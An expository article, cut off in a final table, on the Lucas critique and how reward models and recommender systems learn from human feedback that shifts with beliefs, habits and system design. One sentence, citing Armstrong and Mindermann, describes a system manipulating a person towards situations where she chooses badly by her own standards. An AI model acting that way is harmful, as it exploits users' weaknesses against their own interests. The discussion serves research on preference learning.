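# The Lucas critique and AI systems trained on human preferences

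## The Lucas critique and how machines learn preferences

The Lucas critique is an argument about the limits of statistical prediction in economics. The American economist Robert Lucas presented it at a conference in 1973 and published it in 1976. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices, and used them to predict what a new tax or monetary policy would do. Lucas objected that such equations describe how people behave under the old policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect, so when a new policy changes their expectations, they decide differently and the old equations no longer fit.

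A similar problem may affect AI systems that learn what people want from what people do. Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products a person sees on a website, learn from what people click and watch. Chatbots learn partly from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases, developers gather evidence under one set of circumstances and then build a system that changes those circumstances, sometimes for very many people. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1930s and have a precise vocabulary for it.

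### The framework Lucas criticised

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, began by writing down the method that he thought most of his colleagues were using. An economy in period t has a state y(t), which is a list of quantities such as output, employment and prices. Outside forces x(t) act on it, among them the things a government sets, such as tax rates. Random shocks e(t) act on it too. The next period's state is then

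y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

The economist chooses the general form of F and estimates θ (theta), a list of fixed numbers, from past data. One of those numbers might be the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist writes down a future path for x, runs the equation forward, and compares the outcome with that under another path.

This comparison is meaningful only if θ stays the same when the path of x changes. Lucas argued that it generally will not, because F and θ summarise the rules by which firms and households decide how much to invest, how much to save and what to charge. Each rule is someone's solution to a problem about the future, and it depends on the prices, incomes and taxes they expect. An economist who holds θ constant across policies therefore assumes that people's expectations stay the same while the future changes.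 Lucas called this an "extreme assumption".

In Lucas's simplest example, a household spends a fixed fraction of its "permanent" income, the steady income that would be worth as much as the stream it expects to earn. The household cannot observe this figure, so it estimates it from a weighted average of past incomes, with the most recent years counting most. An econometrician who observes the household over a long period will find that its spending closely follows this average. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement to the household's income. The household immediately raises its spending by the same fixed fraction of the supplement, but the econometrician's fitted equation predicts a slow rise as the supplement enters the average. The error fades with time if the supplement is constant, but not if it grows at a steady rate. Lucas showed that the error also persists under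 policies that make income more variable.

To work out how views of the future would change, Lucas used the hypothesis of rational expectations, which he took from the economist John Muth. Under this hypothesis, people base their decisions on the true probabilities. They can still be wrong in any given year, but they do not err in the same direction year after year. Lucas won the 1995 economics prize for developing and applying this hypothesis, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's page on the award. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015), a history of the critique's reception, points out that rational expectations are one possible solution to the problem Lucas raised and that the problem does not depend on them. The problem arises as long as expectations respond to policy in some systematic way.

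### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas's most concrete example is an investment tax credit, under which the government refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated in 1967 how such tax measures affect investment, and Lucas regarded their work as the best of its type. Their method treated every tax change as permanent, but governments that want to fight a recession make the credit temporary so that firms will buy equipment sooner.

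An example shows why the difference matters. Lucas used a cost of capital r of 14 per cent a year and depreciation d of 15 per cent. The example omits the tax on profits because it does not change the ratios below. Without any credit, a machine priced at 100 costs a firm 29 a year to hold, with 14 for capital and 15 for depreciation.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent credit that everyone believes is permanent. The firm pays 90 for a machine. A year later it still has 85 per cent of the machine, but that is worth only 76.5 because anyone can buy new equipment at the same discount. The year costs the firm 26.1, which is 2.9 less than without the credit. If everyone instead knows that the credit will end after a year, the firm still pays 90, but what it has left is worth the full 85, so the year costs it only 17.6. The firm therefore has good reason to buy as much equipment as it can use before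 the credit ends.

Expectations matter in years without a credit as well. A firm that buys at full price runs the risk that a credit will appear next year and cut the value of what it has just bought. Lucas captured both effects by letting the credit switch on and off at random, with odds that firms know. Let q be the chance that an absent credit appears next year and p the chance that an existing credit continues. When the credit comes on, the capital stock that firms want rises in proportion to

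1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d).

| What firms expect | The expression becomes | Value | Compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit almost never offered, but permanent once offered (q near 0, p near 1) | r + d | 0.29 | 1 |
| Credit off for five years on average, then on for one (q = 1/5, p = 0) | 1 + r + (1 − d)/5 | 1.31 | about 4.5 |
| Credit offered often and always brief (q near 1, p near 0) | 2 + r − d | 1.99 | about 7 |

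The top row is the case Hall and Jorgenson assumed. The bottom row shows that a short-lived credit moves investment more than a permanent one, by a factor of (2 + r − d)/(r + d). Lucas considered the middle row more realistic.

These figures come from a simple model, not from measured investment. The model assumes that firms adjust their capital fully within one year, and Lucas thought a better treatment of delays would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. He also did not claim to know what the actual credit of 1962 had done, because he would have needed to know what rule corporations believed the government was following, and the policy was new. But the size of the gap is hard to dismiss. The firms, the machines and the credit are identical in every row, and the response still differs several-fold because firms' beliefs about next year differ. Data from a period when firms took every tax change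 to be permanent would not show this difference, however many years the data covered.

### The Phillips curve

The critique became influential through the example of the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists thought it meant a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, the pattern arises because sellers see the prices of their own products before they know what has happened to prices in general. When a seller's price goes up, her product may have become more valuable, or all prices may be rising. She allows for both possibilities and produces somewhat more, so total output rises above its trend when inflation is higher than people expected. While average inflation holds steady, expected inflation hardly moves, and the data show a seemingly reliable link between inflation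 and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to trend.

Events seemed to support Lucas's argument. Goutsmedt and colleagues write that the Phillips curve had fitted American data well until the end of the 1960s. Inflation then peaked at 12 per cent in 1974 and at more than 14 per cent in 1980, while unemployment reached 9 per cent in 1975. The economists Lucas had criticised disputed that changed expectations were the main cause.

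The slope of the curve in this model is the product of two quantities. The first reflects tastes and technology, specifically how willing people are to work more now and less later, and how easily firms can store what they make. Lucas expected this quantity to be reasonably stable over time. The second is the weight that sellers give to the possibility that a price rise is particular to their own product. That weight depends on how erratic the general price level has been, and hence on policy. Where the government makes prices in general more volatile, sellers learn to respond less to the price changes they see, and the slope flattens. An economist who fits a line to the data estimates only the product, and cannot tell from the line how much of it reflects tastes and technology and how much reflects sellers' inferences about their surroundings.

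### Autonomy

Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that most of his argument was implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight. He also wrote that the founders of econometrics had largely anticipated it, and referred readers to Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Marschak and Tinbergen understood that a policy could alter the structure of an economy but thought this would rarely happen.

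The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the fullest early statement of this idea in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He asked readers to imagine testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests might yield a very accurate relation between the gas pedal's position and the car's top speed, which a driver could use to hold a given speed. But the relation would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he credited to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy with respect to the car, because they describe how some of its parts work whatever happens to the others.

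Haavelmo also defined autonomy. He considered all the structures that might describe the economy in any situation that could practically arise, and called a relation more autonomous the larger the part of that collection in which it holds. A relation with little autonomy can still persist for decades if nothing disturbs it, and its long record of good predictions is then weak evidence about what will happen when something does. Haavelmo added that autonomy is relative, because any set of relations might turn out to follow from a more basic set.

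The Lucas critique is closely related to Goodhart's law, which in its original form holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions the two together. The Lucas critique is narrower because it concerns a particular cause, in which a policy changes what people expect and they change their decisions as a result.

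### Why economists turned to tastes and technology

Economists distinguish two kinds of model by how each copes with this problem. A reduced-form model is a statistical fit of what people do in given circumstances, with no account of why they do it. A structural model represents the preferences, beliefs and constraints that produce the behaviour, and its makers intend it to hold when circumstances change. (Usage has shifted over the years. For the econometricians who coined the term, a reduced form was one way of writing out a structural model, with the quantities to be explained on one side and the outside forces on the other.)

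*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) recounts Marschak's case for structural models, which starts from a tax on a good that no government has taxed before. If the good had been taxed before, an economist could use data on the effects of those taxes, and a reduced form would be enough. Without such data, the economist needs to know separately how much buyers want at the price they pay and how much sellers offer at the price they receive. Past variation in prices can reveal both relations, provided that some influences have shifted supply alone and others demand alone. Under a tax at rate τ, buyers pay P(1 + τ) while sellers receive P. The economist substitutes these prices into the two relations and solves for the new price and quantity.

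The method works because it connects the new policy to something that has varied before. Buyers presumably react to a higher price the same way whether a tax or a bad harvest caused it. Knowledge of the structure does not help when no such connection exists. Heckman's example is a policy that introduces random taxation to an economy that has never had that kind of uncertainty.

After Lucas, economists located the stable part of their models in what they came to call "deep" parameters, the numbers that describe people's preferences and the technology of production. In the tax credit example, the rate at which a machine wears out and the amount it can produce do not depend on tax law. Customers' demand for the finished product, which rests on their tastes, presumably does not either. The firm's forecast of next year's credit does depend on tax law, and in Lucas's model that forecast appears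 as a separate term. An economist who has estimated the other terms can insert new values of p and q and recompute the firm's decision, which is how Lucas obtained his 4.5.

Lucas's general proposal has the same form. A policy should be a rule with known parameters, which he wrote as λ, and the economist's job is to learn how θ varies with λ. He thought this was possible only where people understand the rule. If a government changes policy without announcing any pattern, people will find out gradually and in ways that no outsider can forecast. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond have to tell them what rule they are following.

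Economists call a quantity policy-invariant if it keeps its value when the rules or systems that people face change. A claim of invariance therefore has to specify which changes it covers. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, notes that "structural" originally described a relation that is invariant to a given class of interventions and can be used to forecast the effects of policies within that class. He also draws from Marschak the point that many questions require only some combination of the structure's parameters that the policy in question does not change. Such a combination is often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

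Lucas assumed that preferences are among the quantities that do not change with policy. He gave reasons to expect the taste component of his Phillips curve to be stable, but he did not test this. The assumption was mild for his purposes, since few people would suppose that a tax credit changes what anyone enjoys. Stable parameters have also been harder to find in practice than in theory, and by 1999 Heckman judged the empirical record of structural models to be mixed at best.

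### How recommender systems and chatbots learn

A recommender system starts from a log of the items it has displayed. For each item, the log records who saw it, where it appeared on the page, and whether the person clicked, watched to the end, shared it or scrolled past. Engineers fit a model that predicts these actions from information about the person, the item and the setting. One common technique gives every user and every item a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until the match between a user's list and an item's list predicts the recorded behaviour well. The system then scores the items it could show next and puts those with the highest scores at the top. People react to the new selection, and their reactions are added to the log.

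In RLHF the raw material is comparison. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which assigns each response a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted odds match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

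*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on the causal assumptions behind this procedure, warns that developers often underestimate the difficulty of the comparison stage by assuming that a simple regression on recorded choices will generalize to texts nobody has judged. The paper recommends asking what would happen if someone intervened on a response, for instance by making it more concise, or if people had a different objective. Marschak's question about the untaxed good is of the same type.

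Lucas's notation carries over fairly easily. The outside forces x become whatever the system shows people, and a new ranking method or a new chatbot is a change of policy. The decision rules of firms and households become a feedback rule, which maps what a person is shown, knows and expects to the choice, click or rating that the person gives. A model of clicks is a reduced-form model because it is fitted to that rule as it stood when the clicks were logged. The reward model is harder to classify. Its score looks like what economists call utility, a number for how much a person values something, and economists use the same formula in structural models of choice. But the score measures a taste only if it would stay the same under other circumstances, which the formula does not ensure.

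The critique may also apply less strongly to learning from preferences than it did to investment. Lucas's mechanism works through expectations, and he allowed that it doesn't apply to decisions in which people can safely ignore the future. A firm that buys a machine has to think about next year, while someone who taps on a video may not be thinking ahead at all.

A preference that a machine has learned may be more like θ or more like a taste that stays fixed. Suppose a woman often clicks on celebrity news. She may simply enjoy it, in which case a model that has learned this will still be right after the rest of her feed changes. She may click because the site has offered her little else, in which case the prediction will fail once better items appear, even though her tastes have not changed. Or she may have noticed that every click brings more of the same, and so skip stories she would like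 to read. The model then underrates her interest, and a different ranking method would change her behaviour. Her clicks alone may not show which explanation is correct.

Months of celebrity news may also give her a liking for it that she did not have before, a possibility Lucas had no need to consider. Economists dealt with an unstable θ by looking beneath it for preferences that policy does not change, but this remedy fails if the system is changing the preferences too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes unrealistically treat preferences as static, even though preferences change and interacting with AI systems may influence them.

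## What a model of human feedback estimates, and what can make it fail

The formula that converts a reward model's scores into the odds of a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With the prompt x written in, and with σ for the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), it becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons. A comparison contributes 0.31 if the model gave the winner a 73 per cent chance, and 1.31 if it gave 27 per cent.

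### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains only the prompt and the two responses. It omits who the person is, what she knows about the subject, how carefully she reads and what she thinks developers will do with her answer.

The model also requires that how often people choose A over B, and B over C, determine how often they choose A over C. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time, each gap in score is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so people must prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. Real choices can be much less consistent. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites numerous studies in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though the same people agree that preferences should not form such a cycle.

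Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, since adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The size of a gap depends on how carefully raters read as well as what they prefer. A careless rater picks the worse response more often, which brings the odds closer to even and narrows the gap, although she may value the two responses exactly as a careful rater does.

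These omissions do little harm while circumstances stay the same. If all raters are in a hurry, their hurry affects the scores, so the scores will predict the choices of other hurried raters well enough.

### The feedback rule in full

A fuller version of the feedback rule has five arguments:

P(feedback) = f(options, information, beliefs, habits, preferences).

| Argument | What it covers | How it might change |
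|---|---|---|
| Options | The responses, songs or posts on offer, and the ways of reacting to them | A site adds better videos or removes a button |
| Information | What the person knows about the options and about the question she is answering | She learns that a fluent answer is false |
| Beliefs | What she expects the system to do with her feedback | She notices that each click brings more of the same |
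| Habits | What she does without thinking about it | She gets used to skipping a video after two seconds |
| Preferences | How much she wants what is on offer | Months of celebrity news give her a taste for it |

A reward model estimates this rule at one setting of most of its arguments. Write I₀, B₀, H₀ and V₀ for the information, beliefs, habits and preferences that people had when they gave their ratings. With enough data, and if choices fit together as Bradley–Terry requires, the gap in scores approaches the logarithm of the odds under those conditions:

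r(A) − r(B) = log [p / (1 − p)], where p = f(A over B; I₀, B₀, H₀, V₀).

Preferences are only one ingredient of p, so the score is more like Lucas's θ than like a fixed taste. The data also depend on which responses people were given to judge. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes recorded preferences as the joint product of the texts a chatbot tends to generate, the hidden features of those texts and their readers' differing contexts.

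*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) uses the term "exogeneity" for the usual assumption that a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm that produced it. The paper argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice because users can be strategic. The wording of the question put to raters may also matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one rewording produced data from which a better reward could be learned, while another gave no consistent improvement.

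### A song that a listener stops liking

Users' beliefs can change their feedback even when their tastes stay the same. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (2022) gives the example of a Spotify user who enjoys a song but does not "like" it, because she does not want recommendations of other songs by the same artist.

For example, suppose a listener values a song at 1, and not pressing the like button is worth 0. Under the old algorithm, a like has no effect that she notices, so she presses the button with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Under a new algorithm, a like leads to many similar songs, which she values at −2. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability falls to σ(−1) = 0.27. An engineer who fits a reduced-form model to the new data will estimate a score of −1 and conclude that she now dislikes the song. If the engineer mixes equal amounts of old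 and new data, the like rate is 50 per cent and the estimated score is 0, as though she were indifferent.

The old model now predicts her likes badly, though it is right that she enjoys the song. The new model predicts her likes well but wrongly implies that she doesn't enjoy the song, so a recommender that uses this model will stop playing a song she wants to hear. Accuracy in predicting feedback is therefore a poor test of whether a system has learned what someone wants.

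Economists would call the listener's feedback strategic, meaning that she chooses it partly for its effect on what the system will do later. But a fall in likes does not prove that she is being strategic, since she may have grown tired of the song. Several explanations fit a like rate of 27 per cent equally well, and they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the platform convinced her that likes no longer affect what she hears.

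| Explanation | Value of the song | Expected effect of a like | Total | Chance of a like once likes have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the song but wants to avoid the flood | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.73 |
| She has grown tired of the song | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Some of both | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |

Data on her likes under the new algorithm alone cannot distinguish between these rows, however much we collect. Economists call this a problem of identification, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind could determine a quantity's value.

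### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

Machine learning researchers have long studied distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the ordinary case, the inputs change but people would still judge them by the same feedback rule. The model can't reliably predict those judgments because its training data included too few items of that kind.

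*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) isolates this case in an experiment. The researchers generated all the feedback by computer from a Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed, known reward, so nobody's tastes, beliefs or habits could change. A first agent learned a task while a reward model learned from comparisons of its behaviour. They then froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from scratch and scored that agent by the true reward.

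In one task, a simulated two-legged robot had to learn to run. With the number of comparisons held fixed, giving the first agent more practice between rounds made it run better but made the new agents run worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons showed almost only good running once the first agent was well practised, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

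A simpler task had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so the reward model saw little of the area outside and sometimes gave high scores to places there. Almost as many new agents did substantially worse than the first agent as did substantially better, and the worse ones got almost no reward. Averaging five reward models removed the problem, because their errors about unfamiliar places partly cancelled out. These were small simulated tasks, and McKinney and colleagues warn that these remedies may not work at a larger scale.

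Reward models for text can fail in a similar way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives an example in which a reward model ranks two answers about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, placing 2 August 1776 above 4 July. The ranking reverses when the August answer is followed by a warning that it may be misleading and the July answer by a note that it is helpful and safe. The paper treats these additions as leaving the human ranking unchanged, which is reasonable here because they don't alter either date.

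In the song example, the listener, the song and the button are the same, but the response has changed. An engineer could in principle distinguish this failure from an ordinary distribution shift by asking people old questions again. After an ordinary distribution shift, people would answer as before, and fresh ratings of the new items would repair the model. If the rule behind their answers has changed, they will answer the old questions differently, and more data from the old period will only make the engineer more confident in the wrong prediction.

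The line between the two depends on which variables the model includes. Let b be the probability the listener assigns to a like bringing the flood. Her probability of pressing the button is then σ(1 − 2b) under both algorithms. If the platform had recorded b along with the song, the change of algorithm would count as a distribution shift, with b moving from 0 to 1 while the rule stayed fixed. In this respect the feedback rule is like Haavelmo's relations, whose autonomy is always relative to a more basic set. But recording b would not be enough, because b is always 0 in the old data. The engineer would still need other evidence about how much the listener dislikes the flood.

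Writers on AI who invoke the Lucas critique do not always have this second failure in mind. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Lucas in arguing that researchers should compare the trade-offs behind human and AI decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Its stability test, however, changes the mix of people in the data, which is closer to a distribution shift than to a change in how people decide. Rodemann and colleagues come closer to Lucas's argument when they discuss what they call reflexivity, meaning that people can react to the conclusions others draw from observing them, and their reaction may make those conclusions false. They trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and apply it to RLHF, where a chatbot's earlier answers may affect how people judge its later ones.

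### Inverse reinforcement learning as structural estimation

The obvious response is to model the reasons for behaviour, as economists did after Lucas. Inverse reinforcement learning is an AI method of this kind. It takes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a value to situations and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns a high total.

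Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the two fields use almost identical probability models but completely different vocabularies. In the economic version, a person adds a private random shock to the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In a common AI version, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her behaviour varied. Both lead to the same formula for choice probabilities. For two options, this formula is the Bradley–Terry logistic curve.

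These models differ from an ordinary reward model in that they include the future. The value of action a in situation s is

v(a, s) = π(a, s) + β E[V(next situation)],

where π is the immediate payoff, V is the value of being in a situation and choosing well from then on, and β is the weight the person gives to the next period. For the listener, π is 1 and the second term is −2. An analyst who knows what she expects to follow a like, and how much she would mind it, can subtract the second term and recover her enjoyment of the song. The analyst can then keep that reward, put in a different rule for what follows a like and compute what she would do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats predictions for redesigned environments in this way. It is the same operation as putting new odds for the tax credit into Lucas's investment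 equation.

A simulation in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that recovering a reward from behaviour can help predictions survive a change, but does not guarantee it. Methods learned from behaviour in an artificial recommender system, which then showed less and less of the preferred genre. Direct imitation of past behaviour, a reduced-form approach, did well when nothing changed and got worse as the change grew. One method that recovered a reward showed no significant decline, but two others lost about 17 percentage points of performance for every additional 10 points of activity in situations absent from the original data.

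A model of human feedback can misjudge what people want because their behaviour also depends on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A listener who plays a song every day may love it and choose sensibly, hate it and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and act from fixed habit. The last description is in effect a reduced-form model.

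Watching a person in more settings does not help identify her reward function. Suppose her behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. An opposite planner that treats every reward as its negative, combined with −R, would produce the same behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such accounts, even though they are contrived. Any account of a person has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The account on which she acts from fixed habit adds almost nothing to that minimum, whereas a realistic description of her wishes and biases adds a good deal. Reversing the signs of both parts also adds hardly any length. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers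 need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply.

This result is less damaging than it may sound, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and nobody seriously thinks that listeners systematically choose the songs they hate. More ordinary cases are harder to judge. Someone who watches short videos until two in the morning may be enjoying herself or failing to stop, and the right system for her would be very different in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann also use the distinction between reward and planner to describe a form of manipulation, in which a system pushes a person towards situations where she chooses badly by her own standards.

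### Which predictions the data can settle

Even if the analyst models the planner correctly, choices don't completely determine payoffs. With two actions and ten situations, there are 20 payoffs to learn but only ten independent choice probabilities to learn them from. The analyst has to fix the other ten payoffs by assumption, for example by setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero in every situation.

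Some predictions are the same whatever the analyst assumes. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives the conditions for this, building on earlier results for particular cases. The table lists the main kinds of change with examples from a video feed.

| Change | Do past choices settle how people will respond? | Example |
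|---|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a payoff | Yes | A payment for each rating, if its worth to users is known in advance |
| Removing an option | Yes, if what follows from the other options stays the same | The site removes the share button |
| Changing what actions lead to | Generally not | A new algorithm responds differently to likes |
| Changing different payoffs by different percentages | Generally not | A redesign halves the unknown effort of writing a review |
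| Giving one group the preferences of another | Only in special cases | New users acquire the tastes of old ones |
| Adding an option | Only if its payoff and consequences are known mixtures of existing ones | The site introduces a new format |

The song example shows why it is hard to predict the effect of changing what follows a like, as a new ranking algorithm does. As long as every like brings a flood of similar songs, the analyst observes only the total value of a like, which is −1. The user might enjoy the song (1) and dislike the flood (−2), or dislike the song (−1) and not care about the flood. A payment worth 0.5 for each like would raise the total to −0.5 in both cases, so the analyst can predict its effect without knowing which is true. But if the algorithm stops sending similar songs, the predicted like rate is 73 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second.

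*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in AI research. For a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned when actions have one set of consequences may lead to the wrong actions when they have another, even if the two sets are almost the same. A small change in how much people care about the future can have the same effect.

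Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that more predictions are identified if choices have no later consequences, or if people give those consequences no weight. A paid rater who compares two chatbot answers and has no stake in what the chatbot becomes is probably close to this case, but a person who expects her own feed to respond to her choices is not. This advantage also disappears if raters start to care how developers will use their answers.

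Even then, new options remain a problem. Economists can predict demand for a new product if it combines attributes of existing products. A reward model relies on a similar assumption when it scores a new kind of text, because nobody has yet compared that kind of text with anything else.

Analysts can often get a definite prediction by assuming more about the form of payoffs, but the prediction is then only as good as the assumption. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues tested this on American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. They used land prices to estimate these costs and rejected that assumption. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting, similar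 to a tax on fertiliser.

The conditions that identify how people will act in a new regime are necessary but not sufficient to identify the change in their welfare. A platform could therefore correctly predict what its users will click under a new algorithm but be unable to tell from their choices whether the change is good for them.

When the data do not settle a prediction, an analyst can report the range of answers consistent with them. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) developed ways to compute such ranges under mild assumptions, such as positive costs. They applied these methods to an earlier study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest return and subsidising the cost of entering export markets gave the lowest. This ranking still held when they weakened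 the original assumptions somewhat, but it was no longer certain when they allowed the amount a firm recovers on leaving the market to vary with circumstances.

More varied data can narrow the range of possible rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from at least two experts can carry over to any environment where actions have new consequences, if the experts share the same reward and act in sufficiently different environments. For a recommender, this would mean observing listeners with the same tastes under two algorithms that respond differently to likes. The method would fail if the algorithms had given the two groups different tastes.

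## How feedback changes with the way it is requested and used

It is hard to tell from a platform's records whether real people behave like the hypothetical listener who stops pressing the like button, because a new algorithm changes both what people see and what they believe about the system. Experimenters can separate the two by giving people different accounts of how a system will use their feedback while showing everyone the same kind of material, or by wording the same question in different ways. If they assign people to groups at random and the groups respond differently, a difference in tastes is unlikely to be the reason.

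### How much answers vary on their own

People sometimes answer the same question differently, even when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a moral choice. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

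On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it least when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

This variation could be partly noise and partly real changes of mind. Suppose a woman always weighs the features the same way but sometimes reads carelessly. Her answers to close cases will vary, but a model fitted to Monday's answers will make much the same predictions as one fitted to Friday's. If she decides during the week that past crimes should not count, the two models' predictions will differ. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions matched slightly less often as the time between sessions grew.

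They then divided people at the median on both measures. Of the 404 people, 147 had relatively stable answers and stable models, and 153 had neither. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, which is the pattern noise alone would produce, and 49 had stable answers but unstable models. The division is rough, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will itself vary from session to session. People with stable answers also tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from choices alone why an individual changed.

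Like careless rating, random variation narrows the gaps between a reward model's scores. If a tenth of all answers flip at random, a response that people would otherwise choose 73 per cent of the time wins only 68 per cent of the time. The estimated gap in scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.77, but the order of the two responses stays the same. Random variation affects both groups in a randomised experiment equally, so it is unlikely to produce a large difference between them. It is a bigger problem for before-and-after comparisons. A company that sees a tenth of its users' answers change after an update needs to know how many would have changed without the update.

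### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategic feedback directly. In their model, a system recommends a song Z and the user responds with some behaviour B, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing like. She gets enjoyment U(Z, B). A naive user chooses whatever behaviour she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic user chooses how to behave so as to maximise the expected total over T songs,

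E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)],

where the later songs depend on her earlier behaviour through the algorithm that she believes the platform uses. Her belief does not have to be correct. If T is 1, she has no future recommendations to influence and behaves like a naive user.

A naive user's behaviour therefore depends neither on her beliefs about the algorithm nor on how many recommendations are still to come. Cen and colleagues varied both in an experiment using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. They told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.

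Participants first listened for five minutes, behaving as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. They gave a third group no new information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so nothing participants did affected what they heard next.

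Participants told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The table shows the average effect of each message.

| What participants heard | Compared with | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks, such as pause |
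|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm watches likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The algorithm watches listening time | No information | −3.0 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| You will receive recommendations | You will not be told of any | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

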